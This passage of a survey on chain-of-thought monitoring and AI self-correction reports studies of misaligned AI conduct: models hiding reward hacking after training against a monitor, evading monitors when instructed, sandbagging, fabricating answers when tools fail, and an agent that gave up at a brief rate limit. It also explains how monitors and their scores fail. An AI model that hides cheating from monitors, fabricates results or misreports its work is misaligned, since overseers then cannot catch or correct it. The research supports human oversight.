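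Zaman and Srivastava object to the evidence for this scepticism, much of which comes from hint tests. They argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a model's computation is spread over a huge number of operations and any readable account must leave some of it out. They tested this on three smaller models and, in part, on two larger ones. The hints came from a professor, from metadata or from black squares marking the suggested answer. The smaller models' reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in roughly 80% of cases or more. The researchers then examined these failures in three ways.

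To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, the researchers replaced it with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In many settings with the smaller models, it changed in more than 20% of the cases that had failed the hint test. For Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models, the answer changed in only 32 of 890 cases (3.6%). With metadata hints, it changed in one of 659. For Qwen-3-32B, it changed in about 26% of cases. The researchers also made the smaller models unlearn individual steps of the reasoning. More than half of the usable cases passed this test for two of the three models, but for one of them, Llama-3-8B, only 122 of 2,503 cases were usable, largely because the model had often written no real reasoning.

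Even passing such a test shows only that the written reasoning influenced the answer. In an example from Zaman and Srivastava, the reasoning reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to remain unobstructed, which supported the hinted answer. This reasoning may have moved the model towards its answer, but it leaves out why the model produced an argument for that answer.

**Would the hint appear with more attempts?** They sampled the reasoning 128 times for each question and kept the samples that switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of these *n* samples mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* random samples does so is

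1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% for the model gemma-3-4b at *k* = 16. It stayed low for metadata and black squares in most of the models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a steady rise with *k* points to incompleteness, and that the difference between hints rules out the idea that models simply mention a hint now and then at random.

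Neither argument is convincing. If any sample mentions the hint, the chance of at least one mention always rises with *k*, whatever the cause. Different rates of mention would also explain the difference between hints. On one set of school science questions, gemma-3-4b's reasoning acknowledged the professor in about 17% of switched cases and the metadata in about 0.4%. If attempts were independent at these rates, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 95% of the time for the professor and 7% for the metadata, which is roughly the pattern in the experiment. An overseer usually reads only one explanation, so the rate for a single attempt matters more to her than the rate across 16.

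**Does the hint work through the reasoning?** This is the strongest part of the reply. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated two effects:

- direct effect = *p*(with hint, old reasoning) − *p*(without hint, old reasoning)
- indirect effect = *p*(without hint, new reasoning) − *p*(without hint, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote when it was given the hint but didn't mention it. For all three smaller models, the professor's hint had an indirect effect clearly above zero, so the new reasoning carried some of the hint's influence on the answer. But the direct effect was often about as large, so much of the influence did not pass through the written reasoning. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of metadata hints was negative.

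The experiments also depend on a language model that judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Checked against human labels, it had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. For the 100 labelled cases, these figures imply that it found only 5 of 16 real acknowledgements and reported 9 that didn't exist. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate was about right, but the model misclassified many individual cases. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first set of tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint and found similar trends, which makes the misclassification less of a concern.

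The reply shows that when written reasoning omits a hint, this doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. This corrects an overstatement but is of little help to an overseer. If a loan officer's explanation leaves out the one fact that decided the case, it hardly matters to the applicant whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava consider the hint test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, and they don't claim that all reasoning is faithful. The two sides disagree more about the meaning of "faithful" than about whether anyone should rely on reasoning text alone.

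### Judging a single case

Acknowledgement rates describe a model's reasoning on average, but an overseer has to decide whether to trust a particular piece of reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains over 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models on logic, mathematics, biology and factual questions. Two experts labelled each piece as faithful or unfaithful and noted which steps made a piece unfaithful.

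The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 23% of correct answers and 52% of wrong answers. Whether an answer is correct is therefore only weak evidence of whether the reasoning behind it is faithful. Faithful reasoning can contain a mistake, and it is then very useful to an overseer because it shows exactly where the model went wrong.

Shen and colleagues then compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning automatically, using the F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful cases found with the share of flagged cases that were unfaithful. Lanham's test of adding mistakes scored 66.7 on one model's mathematics but only 15.4 on another's biology. In mathematics, each step usually depends on the one before, so a planted mistake tends to affect the answer. Asking a language model to judge the whole text worked best overall. This method scored between 68 and 79 on Llama-3.1-8B's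 reasoning but only between 42 and 55 on that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the more capable model. Unfaithful reasoning from better models may be harder to recognise, but it is also rarer, which tends to lower F1 scores.

Nobody can observe the process that the reasoning is supposed to match, so the experts relied on visible signs, such as skipped steps and one-sided arguments. The language model that judged the text had access to the same signs, so its agreement with the experts may reflect only the same flaws in the writing. A smooth argument that conceals a hint could mislead both. The labels are therefore closer to careful judgements of plausibility than to measurements of faithfulness. The hint test involves a known influence, but only one that the researcher has planted.

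For an important decision, an overseer can test for an influence directly, as the hint test does, without settling whether the written reasoning is faithful. If she suspects that a customer's opinion swayed the model, she can delete the opinion and ask again, preferably several times, since answers also vary by chance. As with attributions, the reasoning can suggest what to test, but its failure to mention a factor is only weak evidence that the factor had no influence.

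## Scoring what a monitor can read from a model's reasoning

An overseer can stop a harmful action without fully knowing how the model decided on it, as long as she can tell that something is wrong. Some researchers have therefore shifted from asking whether written reasoning is faithful to asking whether a *monitor* can use it to predict a property that matters, such as whether the model cheated on a task. The monitor is a person or, usually, another language model that reads the reasoning. *Monitorability* is how accurately the monitor predicts the property.

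*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with long multiplication. A model that knows that 2 × 2 = 4 may skip this step in its written work. The reasoning is then not a fully faithful record of the computation, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement for a safety measure, and hard or impossible to measure. Monitoring can fail because the reasoning leaves out relevant information, or because the monitor doesn't understand the information it includes.

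Whether a model cheated is usually easier to verify than what happened inside its network, so monitorability is easier to test. But the result depends on the monitor as well as the model. A score from one language model reading another's reasoning doesn't measure how well a tired engineer would spot cheating in the same text.

### Three types of test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three types:

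- Intervention: researchers change the model's input, as in the hint test, and check whether the monitor finds evidence in the reasoning of why the behaviour changed.
- Process: the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property: researchers can check a property of the output independently. If a coding task is impossible to solve honestly, for example, a program that passes its tests must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this from the reasoning.

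In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor. The main exception was Scruples, a test of whether the reasoning reveals that a model is telling the user what they want to hear, where monitorability was very low. A good average score can therefore hide a weakness that matters to an overseer.

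OpenAI also found that a small model that reasons at length can be about as capable as a large model that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". It trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Follow-up questions helped too. Researchers asked models questions such as whether they had meaningfully used the hint, and gave the monitor the new responses. The monitor gained more from the reasoning behind a response than from the response itself, so an overseer who asks the model what it did and reads only its answer would miss some of the benefit. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

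### The g-mean score

OpenAI's main score is called g-mean². Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, calculate it as

g-mean² = *H* × (1 − *F*),

where *H* is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags and *F* is the share of negative cases that it flags by mistake. This is the square of the measure that Hase and Potts used, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing again scores zero.

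G-mean² can fall while accuracy rises. In the first section's example, persuasive explanations made the overseer more accurate but would have lowered her g-mean² from 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 to 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49.

However, the score does not reflect how rare harmful outputs are. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful and two monitors each read a million outputs.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
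| Harmful outputs flagged (of 100) | 90 | 82 |
| Sound outputs flagged (of 999,900) | 99,990 | 9,999 |
| g-mean² | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The scores are the same, but monitor A produces ten times as many false alarms for someone to review. Whether the eight extra catches are worth it depends on how bad the harm is and how many people can review alerts.

### Deriving the intervention score

Intervention tests need a more complicated score, because a model that gives the hinted answer may have reached it without the hint. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) derives such a score step by step.

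Suppose researchers ask a model the same question 1,000 times without a hint and 1,000 times with one, and the model reasons before every answer. It gives the hinted answer 200 times without the hint and 600 times with it. In Bürger's notation, *p*₀₁ = 0.20 and *p*₁₁ = 0.60, where the first index is 1 if the hint is present and the second is 1 if the model reasons.

Bürger and colleagues assume that when the hint is present, the model still reaches the hinted answer without its influence at most 20% of the time. That accounts for no more than 200 of the 600 answers, so the hint must have influenced at least 400. As a fraction of the hinted answers, this is

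*R* = max(0, *p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) / *p*₁₁ = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67.

Next, a monitor reads the reasoning behind the 600 answers and finds that 60 of them present the hint as a reason. The articulation rate *a* is 60/600 = 0.10. The score compares this with the minimum rate of influence:

score = min(1, *a* / *R*) = 0.10 / 0.67 = 0.15.

The reasoning mentions the influence 60 times when it should have mentioned it at least 400 times. The same calculation was used in the previous section to correct for accidental switches, which raised one of Young's acknowledgement rates from 35.5% to about 50%.

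The score favors the model because the hint may also have influenced some of the 200 answers that the model could have reached anyway. If so, the reasoning should have mentioned the hint more than 400 times. The derivation also assumes that a factor with a sizeable effect on the answer is important enough to mention. To make this assumption plausible, Bürger and colleagues exclude cases where the factor raises the rate of the target answer by less than eight percentage points.

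OpenAI multiplies the intervention score by a factor for false alarms. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this factor as the geometric mean of two shares: the share of responses without the hint that the monitor correctly clears, and the same share for responses that had the hint but did not give the hinted answer. If both are 95%, the example's final score is 0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 0.14. Bürger and colleagues leave the factor out because a hint can influence a response without producing the hinted answer, so the second group are not reliable negatives. They acknowledge that without it, a model could get a perfect score by claiming that everything in the prompt influenced it.

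### Sets of responses and single responses

The score describes a set of responses, not individual ones. Researchers run the model separately with and without the hint, so they know that the hint influenced at least 400 of the 600 answers, but not which ones. If a response doesn't mention the hint, the hint may not have influenced it.

Fu and colleagues show how much this matters. They consider the answers that the hint caused, meaning those that the model would not have given without it, and ask what share of these the monitor detects. All 60 mentions could be among the caused answers, or none could. The true detection rate therefore lies somewhere between 0 and 0.15. In general, its limits are

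max(0, (*a* + *R* − 1) / *R*) and min(1, *a* / *R*).

The score is itself the upper limit, so it shows the best the monitor might be doing. Suppose the reasoning mentioned the hint in 420 of the 600 answers. The score would be a perfect 1, but the mentions could include all 200 of the answers that the hint didn't cause and only 220 of the 400 that it did. The monitor would then detect 55% of the answers that the hint caused. Running the model more often doesn't narrow this range. The limits meet only if the model never gives the target answer without the hint.

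Using too few runs causes a separate problem. OpenAI originally ran each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept every question where the intervention seemed to have an effect. If the intervention has no effect, chance alone makes it look effective on about half the questions, and the reasoning then loses points for not mentioning an influence that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues found that this had distorted their own results. It had made monitorability appear to drop on a test of *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance) during one large training run, when the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. They now use some runs to decide whether a question counts and the others to calculate its score. With this change, the later part of the training run had too few valid questions for them to report a score.

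### Does a model reveal what it has to reason about?

Another weakness of hint tests is that a model can often choose the hinted answer without reasoning, so whatever it writes may be a rationalisation. According to Bürger and colleagues, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach the answer. This is plausible, since a model that cannot solve a problem internally has to write out some of the work. In the paper's experiments, monitorability was perfect or close to it. If the result held generally, it would be very reassuring, because complicated misbehaviour probably takes a lot of reasoning.

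Bürger and colleagues object that reasoning can be necessary for the answer without being necessary for the factor that the monitor is looking for. They distinguish several levels, which they illustrate with a model that diagnoses patients:

- Level 0: the model may not need to reason. The case may be easy enough to diagnose immediately.
- Level 1: the model needs to reason to reach the diagnosis, but the monitored factor can affect it separately. The model might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in a single step without writing about it.
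- Level 2: the factor cannot take effect separately from the reasoning. Age might slightly bias many steps, none of which is mainly about age.
- Level 3: the model has to devote some minimum number of consecutive steps mainly to the factor.

To test Level 1, the researchers used tasks that the models could rarely solve without reasoning. In one, a model diagnosed thyroid patients with one of ten conditions, using 22 entries such as age, medication and laboratory values. They removed one entry at a time and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis, with up to 2,000 samples of reasoning for each version. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning used the entry or merely repeated it. Its labels agreed with human labels in 93% to 95% of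 cases.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. Each percentage covers only patients for whom that entry had a sizeable effect. Both influences were almost always missing from the model's reasoning, so both scores were close to zero. The influence of age and sex was also often missing from its reasoning on a second medical task, which had 48 possible diagnoses.

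The researchers then tested whether the two thyroid entries influenced the answer separately from the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the entry, found the point where its preferred answer stopped changing, and added the entry without changing the reasoning. This produced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. Most of the influence therefore went through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or above.

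Bürger and Emmons may both be right. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons's tasks were very likely at Level 3, and they expect reasoning to become monitorable at that level if the model has to spend enough steps on the factor. If so, a monitor might notice an agent planning a complicated theft but miss a hiring model's bias against women, because the model doesn't have to deliberate about sex to be biased. Bürger's evidence comes from harmless tasks and from models with at most 31 billion parameters, and nobody has yet measured which level most dangerous behaviour reaches. A patient's sex can also be a good reason for a diagnosis. But the experiments do show that necessary reasoning isn't always readable.

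### Agreement across tasks and models

A single monitorability score for a model would be useful if models that did well on one test also did well on others. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models and compared their g-mean² scores at many points during training. Scores for science, coding and general questions were strongly correlated, but mathematics scores were less so.

This is weaker evidence of a general trait than it seems, because the first three areas all used similar hint tests and the agreement may reflect how readily a model reports hints. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the correlation was lower for mathematics partly because those tests used different interventions. They also found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between monitorability and task performance.

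A change to a model can make its reasoning harder to monitor on some tasks but not others. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times for each word or word fragment, which allows more computation without producing more text. When they doubled the number of loops in a 1.4-billion-parameter model and told it to conceal what had influenced its answer, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science, but five of the eight tasks showed no consistent decline. Looped models as a group were not clearly less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

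*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares the monitorability of two language models, DiffusionGemma and Gemma, on OpenAI's public tests. The two scored similarly, even though DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, which would normally make it harder to monitor. The only available outcome-property test gave no result because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. OpenAI expects this to happen more often as models become better behaved. Good behaviour in tests can therefore leave a model without a monitorability score for misbehaviour, without showing whether a monitor would catch it misbehaving in real use.

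### What training does to the scores

Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. OpenAI examined two of its largest such runs in 2025 and found that monitorability rose at first and then changed little, but cautioned that much longer training might reduce monitorability.

Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in their small models, but with large differences between types of training data. The table shows the change in g-mean², a metric that runs from 0 to 1. The first column is the best improvement within the first 300 steps, and the second is any further gain up to step 800.

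| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Taking the best of several noisy measurements probably exaggerates the early gains. The researchers also found little sign that the answers depended more on the reasoning than before. The models seemed to have become more predictable and more attentive to the prompt, so they may have mentioned hints more often without revealing more about how they reached their answers.

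These experiments did not reward or punish the reasoning itself. According to Fu and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when training does. Access to the reasoning made monitors better at catching *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded. But training a model against such a monitor can encourage it to hide the cheating. The penalty applies only when the monitor notices cheating, so a model can avoid it either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it in its reasoning.

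This is a particularly harmful form of Goodhart's law, because the number of alerts falls in both cases. A manager who tracks only alerts would see an improvement while oversight got worse. Researchers could detect the problem with the monitorability score, but only if they had an independent way to identify cheating.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitorability may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI has a policy of avoiding strong training pressure on models' reasoning, but it accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs. It reported finding no sign that this damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

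Developers can also train models to be easier to monitor. Fu and colleagues tried three methods, one of which directly rewarded reasoning from which another language model could detect the intervention's influence. All three generally raised both the usual score and the lower limit on the true detection rate. But on one set of logic questions, training raised a small model's usual score by 12.45 points and lowered the version that uses the lower limit by 6.22. A developer who published only the usual score could claim an improvement that may not exist.

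*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that uses no monitor and instead rewards reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. Training without a particular monitor reduces the risk that the model learns to fool it, but the reasoning could still be informative about the output without revealing the property an overseer cares about.

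### GPT-6 Astra and later results

The most prominent reported decline in monitorability is in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes could. OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from such tests and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol.

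*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes the model's system card (OpenAI's technical safety report) as also reporting a decrease on the company's standard monitorability evaluations. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower scores than Sol's at most output lengths. Shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor, but lower scores at the same length suggest that Astra's reasoning is also less informative.

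Better behaviour can make up for weaker monitoring, but only to a degree. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times in a million tasks and monitors catch 90% of cases, so they miss 10. If the newer model misbehaves half as often but monitors catch only 70% of cases, they miss 15. OpenAI's overview also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks. If the flagging system relied on the models' reasoning, some of that reduction could come from Astra's lower monitorability.

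OpenAI also tracks *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model would struggle to disguise its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3% of cases in March 2026. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives 60.9% for Astra. On the same test, Sol scored 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%. The March figure is for longer reasoning, which is harder to control, so only the other three are comparable with each other.

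Controllability is an imperfect proxy for monitorability. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) compared twelve models in *The First Few Tokens Matter* and found that those better at adding things to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be more monitorable. Only the ability to leave things out was sometimes associated with lower monitorability. An overall controllability score combines these abilities, so it could rise without any loss of monitorability.

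OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, although in March it seemed to reduce it by more than a factor of ten. Training on text that other models wrote can also increase controllability. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute has reached a similar view from its own tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

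In one recent test, access to the model's reasoning made monitoring worse. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI found the opposite in 2025. The number of cases and the cause are unknown, so it is too early to conclude that monitors should ignore reasoning. AISI points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. The reasoning may also have made the violations sound justified, much as explanations in Bansal's experiments made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

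### Who reads the reasoning, and when

Monitorability scores leave out most of what happens between a suspicious line of reasoning and an intervention. In the tests, a monitor reads the reasoning and gives a verdict, and the score is the same whether the verdict comes before or after the agent acts. Investigators can read an agent's reasoning after an incident, but by then the damage may be irreversible.

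Suppose a monitor flags 90% of an agent's harmful actions, reviewers open half of the alerts before the action is complete, and they make the right decision on 80% of those. They prevent 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of the harmful actions. A monitor that flagged every harmful action would raise this to 40%. Opening every alert in time would raise it to 72%, with no change in monitorability. In Sterz's terms, readable reasoning gives overseers epistemic access, but they also need the causal power to intervene before the action is complete.

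OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment, including by customers' agents. Its safety overview describes this monitoring as an additional layer of protection but doesn't report how many harmful actions it stops, or how quickly. Blocking flagged actions automatically would remove the wait for a reviewer, but every false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work. With monitor A from the earlier table, there would be about 100,000 interruptions per million outputs to stop 90 harmful ones, and most companies would probably turn off automatic blocking within a day.

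## Whether models find, fix and report their own errors

Reviewers would have fewer alerts to handle if models caught their own mistakes. In *self-correction*, a model revises its own output, with or without outside feedback. It could be the fastest kind of error recovery, because it doesn't require waiting for a person.

Suppose a company asks an agent for its total revenue, and a database query returns only half of the rows. To recover, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault in the query and fix it, perhaps by finding the missing rows elsewhere. It also needs to tell its overseer what happened. These are separate abilities, but a benchmark that checks only the final total combines them in one score. That score doesn't show which step failed when the total is wrong, or whether the agent would have reported the fault when the total is right. An agent that answers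 that half the data is missing gets zero, the same as one that makes up a number.

### Asking a model to check its answer

In 2023, several studies reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having a model answer a question, review its answer, then answer again in light of the review. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

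| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the answer key, reviewing made every result worse. GPT-3.5 lost almost half its accuracy on the multiple-choice common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them. The gains with the key are misleading because the key prevents the model from changing a right answer, so even guessing again at random on the wrong answers would raise the score.

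*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same flaw in other studies. It also found that some researchers gave the model a poor prompt for its first answer and a good one for its correction. For example, they didn't ask for a harmless answer at first, then asked the model to remove anything harmful. In another task, a model had to write text containing a given list of words. With the original study's prompts, self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang's team wrote a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first answer, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

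The survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which mainly covers work up to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks just by prompting themselves for feedback. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program, or after extensive training. It also worked when checking an answer was much easier than producing one, as when a model has listed politicians born in New York and can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was producing good feedback, since models could usually improve an answer once they had it.

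### Locating a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error finding and error correction separately. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on simple tasks and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, the model left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step of sorting four words alphabetically. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none only 52.87% of the time.

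To test fixing, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. It rewrote that step and continued from there. This turned 18% to 44% of wrong answers into right ones, depending on the task, but it also spoiled up to 11% of right answers. (A right answer can follow from reasoning that contains a mistake, so the model sometimes rewrote reasoning that had led to a right answer.)

For word sorting, PaLM 2 fixed 23.53% of wrong answers and spoiled 11.11% of right ones. Applied to 1,000 answers, half of them right, these rates give:

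| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 118 |
| Right to wrong | 56 |
| Right before and after | 444 |
| Wrong before and after | 382 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 56.2%, but the model made almost one right answer wrong for every two wrong answers it fixed. A model that fixed 62 answers and made no new mistakes would get the same score. The difference matters if someone has already relied on the first answers, or if the new mistakes are more serious than the old ones.

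Whether correction helps overall also depends on how good the model was to begin with. If *a* is the original accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers fixed and *s* the share of right answers spoiled, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*,

which is positive only if *a* is below *f* / (*f* + *s*). For word sorting, this limit is about 68%. On a task that involved tracking shuffled objects, where the model fixed 43.92% and spoiled 6.67%, it is about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that correction on this task would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The spoiling rates are rough because there were only 45 right answers for most tasks, so 11.11% means five answers. Still, a habit of self-correction that helps a weak model can hurt a strong one unless it also spoils fewer right answers.

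*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that some later models still had trouble locating mistakes, even when they could look at the correct solution.

### Mistakes in a model's own text

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 = 3, but when the same statement was in its own reply, it stopped writing without correcting it.

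Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it by

1 − (accuracy after its own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake).

On average, 14 open-weight models without reasoning training recovered from mistakes in their own text 64.5% less often than from the same mistakes in the user's text.

Simple changes brought out much of this ability. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training data includes many corrections, had a small or even negative blind spot. After a mistake in its own text, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 84.3% of the time with extended reasoning turned on and 11.7% with it off. The pessimistic results of 2023 therefore don't describe reasoning models well.

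A model with a small blind spot can still miss many mistakes. On one set of maths problems, a reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 48.9% of its own mistakes and 49.1% of the user's, so its blind spot was close to zero, but it got about half of the problems wrong.

The planted mistakes may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer appears as its own output. That could remove the blind spot, but the model will still miss mistakes it doesn't recognise in someone else's text, as in Tsui's test.

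### Agents whose tools fail

Agents get much of their useful feedback from tools, such as databases and file systems, which can fail. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks and caused nine kinds of tool failure, including timeouts, locked databases and incomplete data. They sorted the 2,100 runs by the agent's final answer. An agent could recover and give the right answer, assert a wrong or unsupported one, or fail honestly, usually by reporting that the data was unavailable.

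| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

Claude Haiku and DeepSeek have similar scores in the first column, but when they failed, Haiku gave a made-up answer about half the time and DeepSeek about a sixth of the time. A benchmark that reported only the first column would miss this difference. The last column may matter more than the first to an overseer who has to decide which answers to check.

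The kind of failure mattered more than the choice of agent. When a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs. One agent received only half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. When the system denied permission, agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs. Agents usually reported errors that came with an error message but were much worse at noticing errors that didn't.

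Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which combined a stronger language model with simple programs that checked the agent's figures against the tools' output. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. In an early version, the monitor asked the language model whether the answer was made up. Of that version's 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. The programs were more reliable, but they would probably miss an answer that correctly summed only half the rows, because it would agree with the tool's output.

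*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on GitLab, a platform for software projects, and checked both the final state and the steps the agent took. In 318 of 1,879 runs, the agent left the right files and records, which would have passed a test of the final state alone, but failed the full requirements. In 311 of these, the agent hadn't read the material it was supposed to. It could still file the right report because the prompt contained the report's text.

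Gupta also tested whether advice helps agents recover. When GPT-4o mini was about to stop early, it received either a neutral reminder or a list of unfinished steps with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. The advice lowered its success rate from 65.7% to 57.4%. In all 20 cases where only the advised agent failed, the obstacle was a rate limit of one or five seconds. The agent could have waited but reported that it couldn't finish, which made it less useful but not less honest. The instruction to report may have caused this behavior, although Gupta could not isolate the cause.

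Newer models do much better on this benchmark. In later experiments, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed every recoverable case observed, with or without advice. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain why agents improve. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compared two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model over 1,350 runs and found that, when tools failed, the larger model lost at least as large a share of its normal score as the smaller one. It also found some evidence that error handling in the surrounding software mattered more than size. If so, a good recovery score may reflect the software as much as the model.

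### Training models to confess

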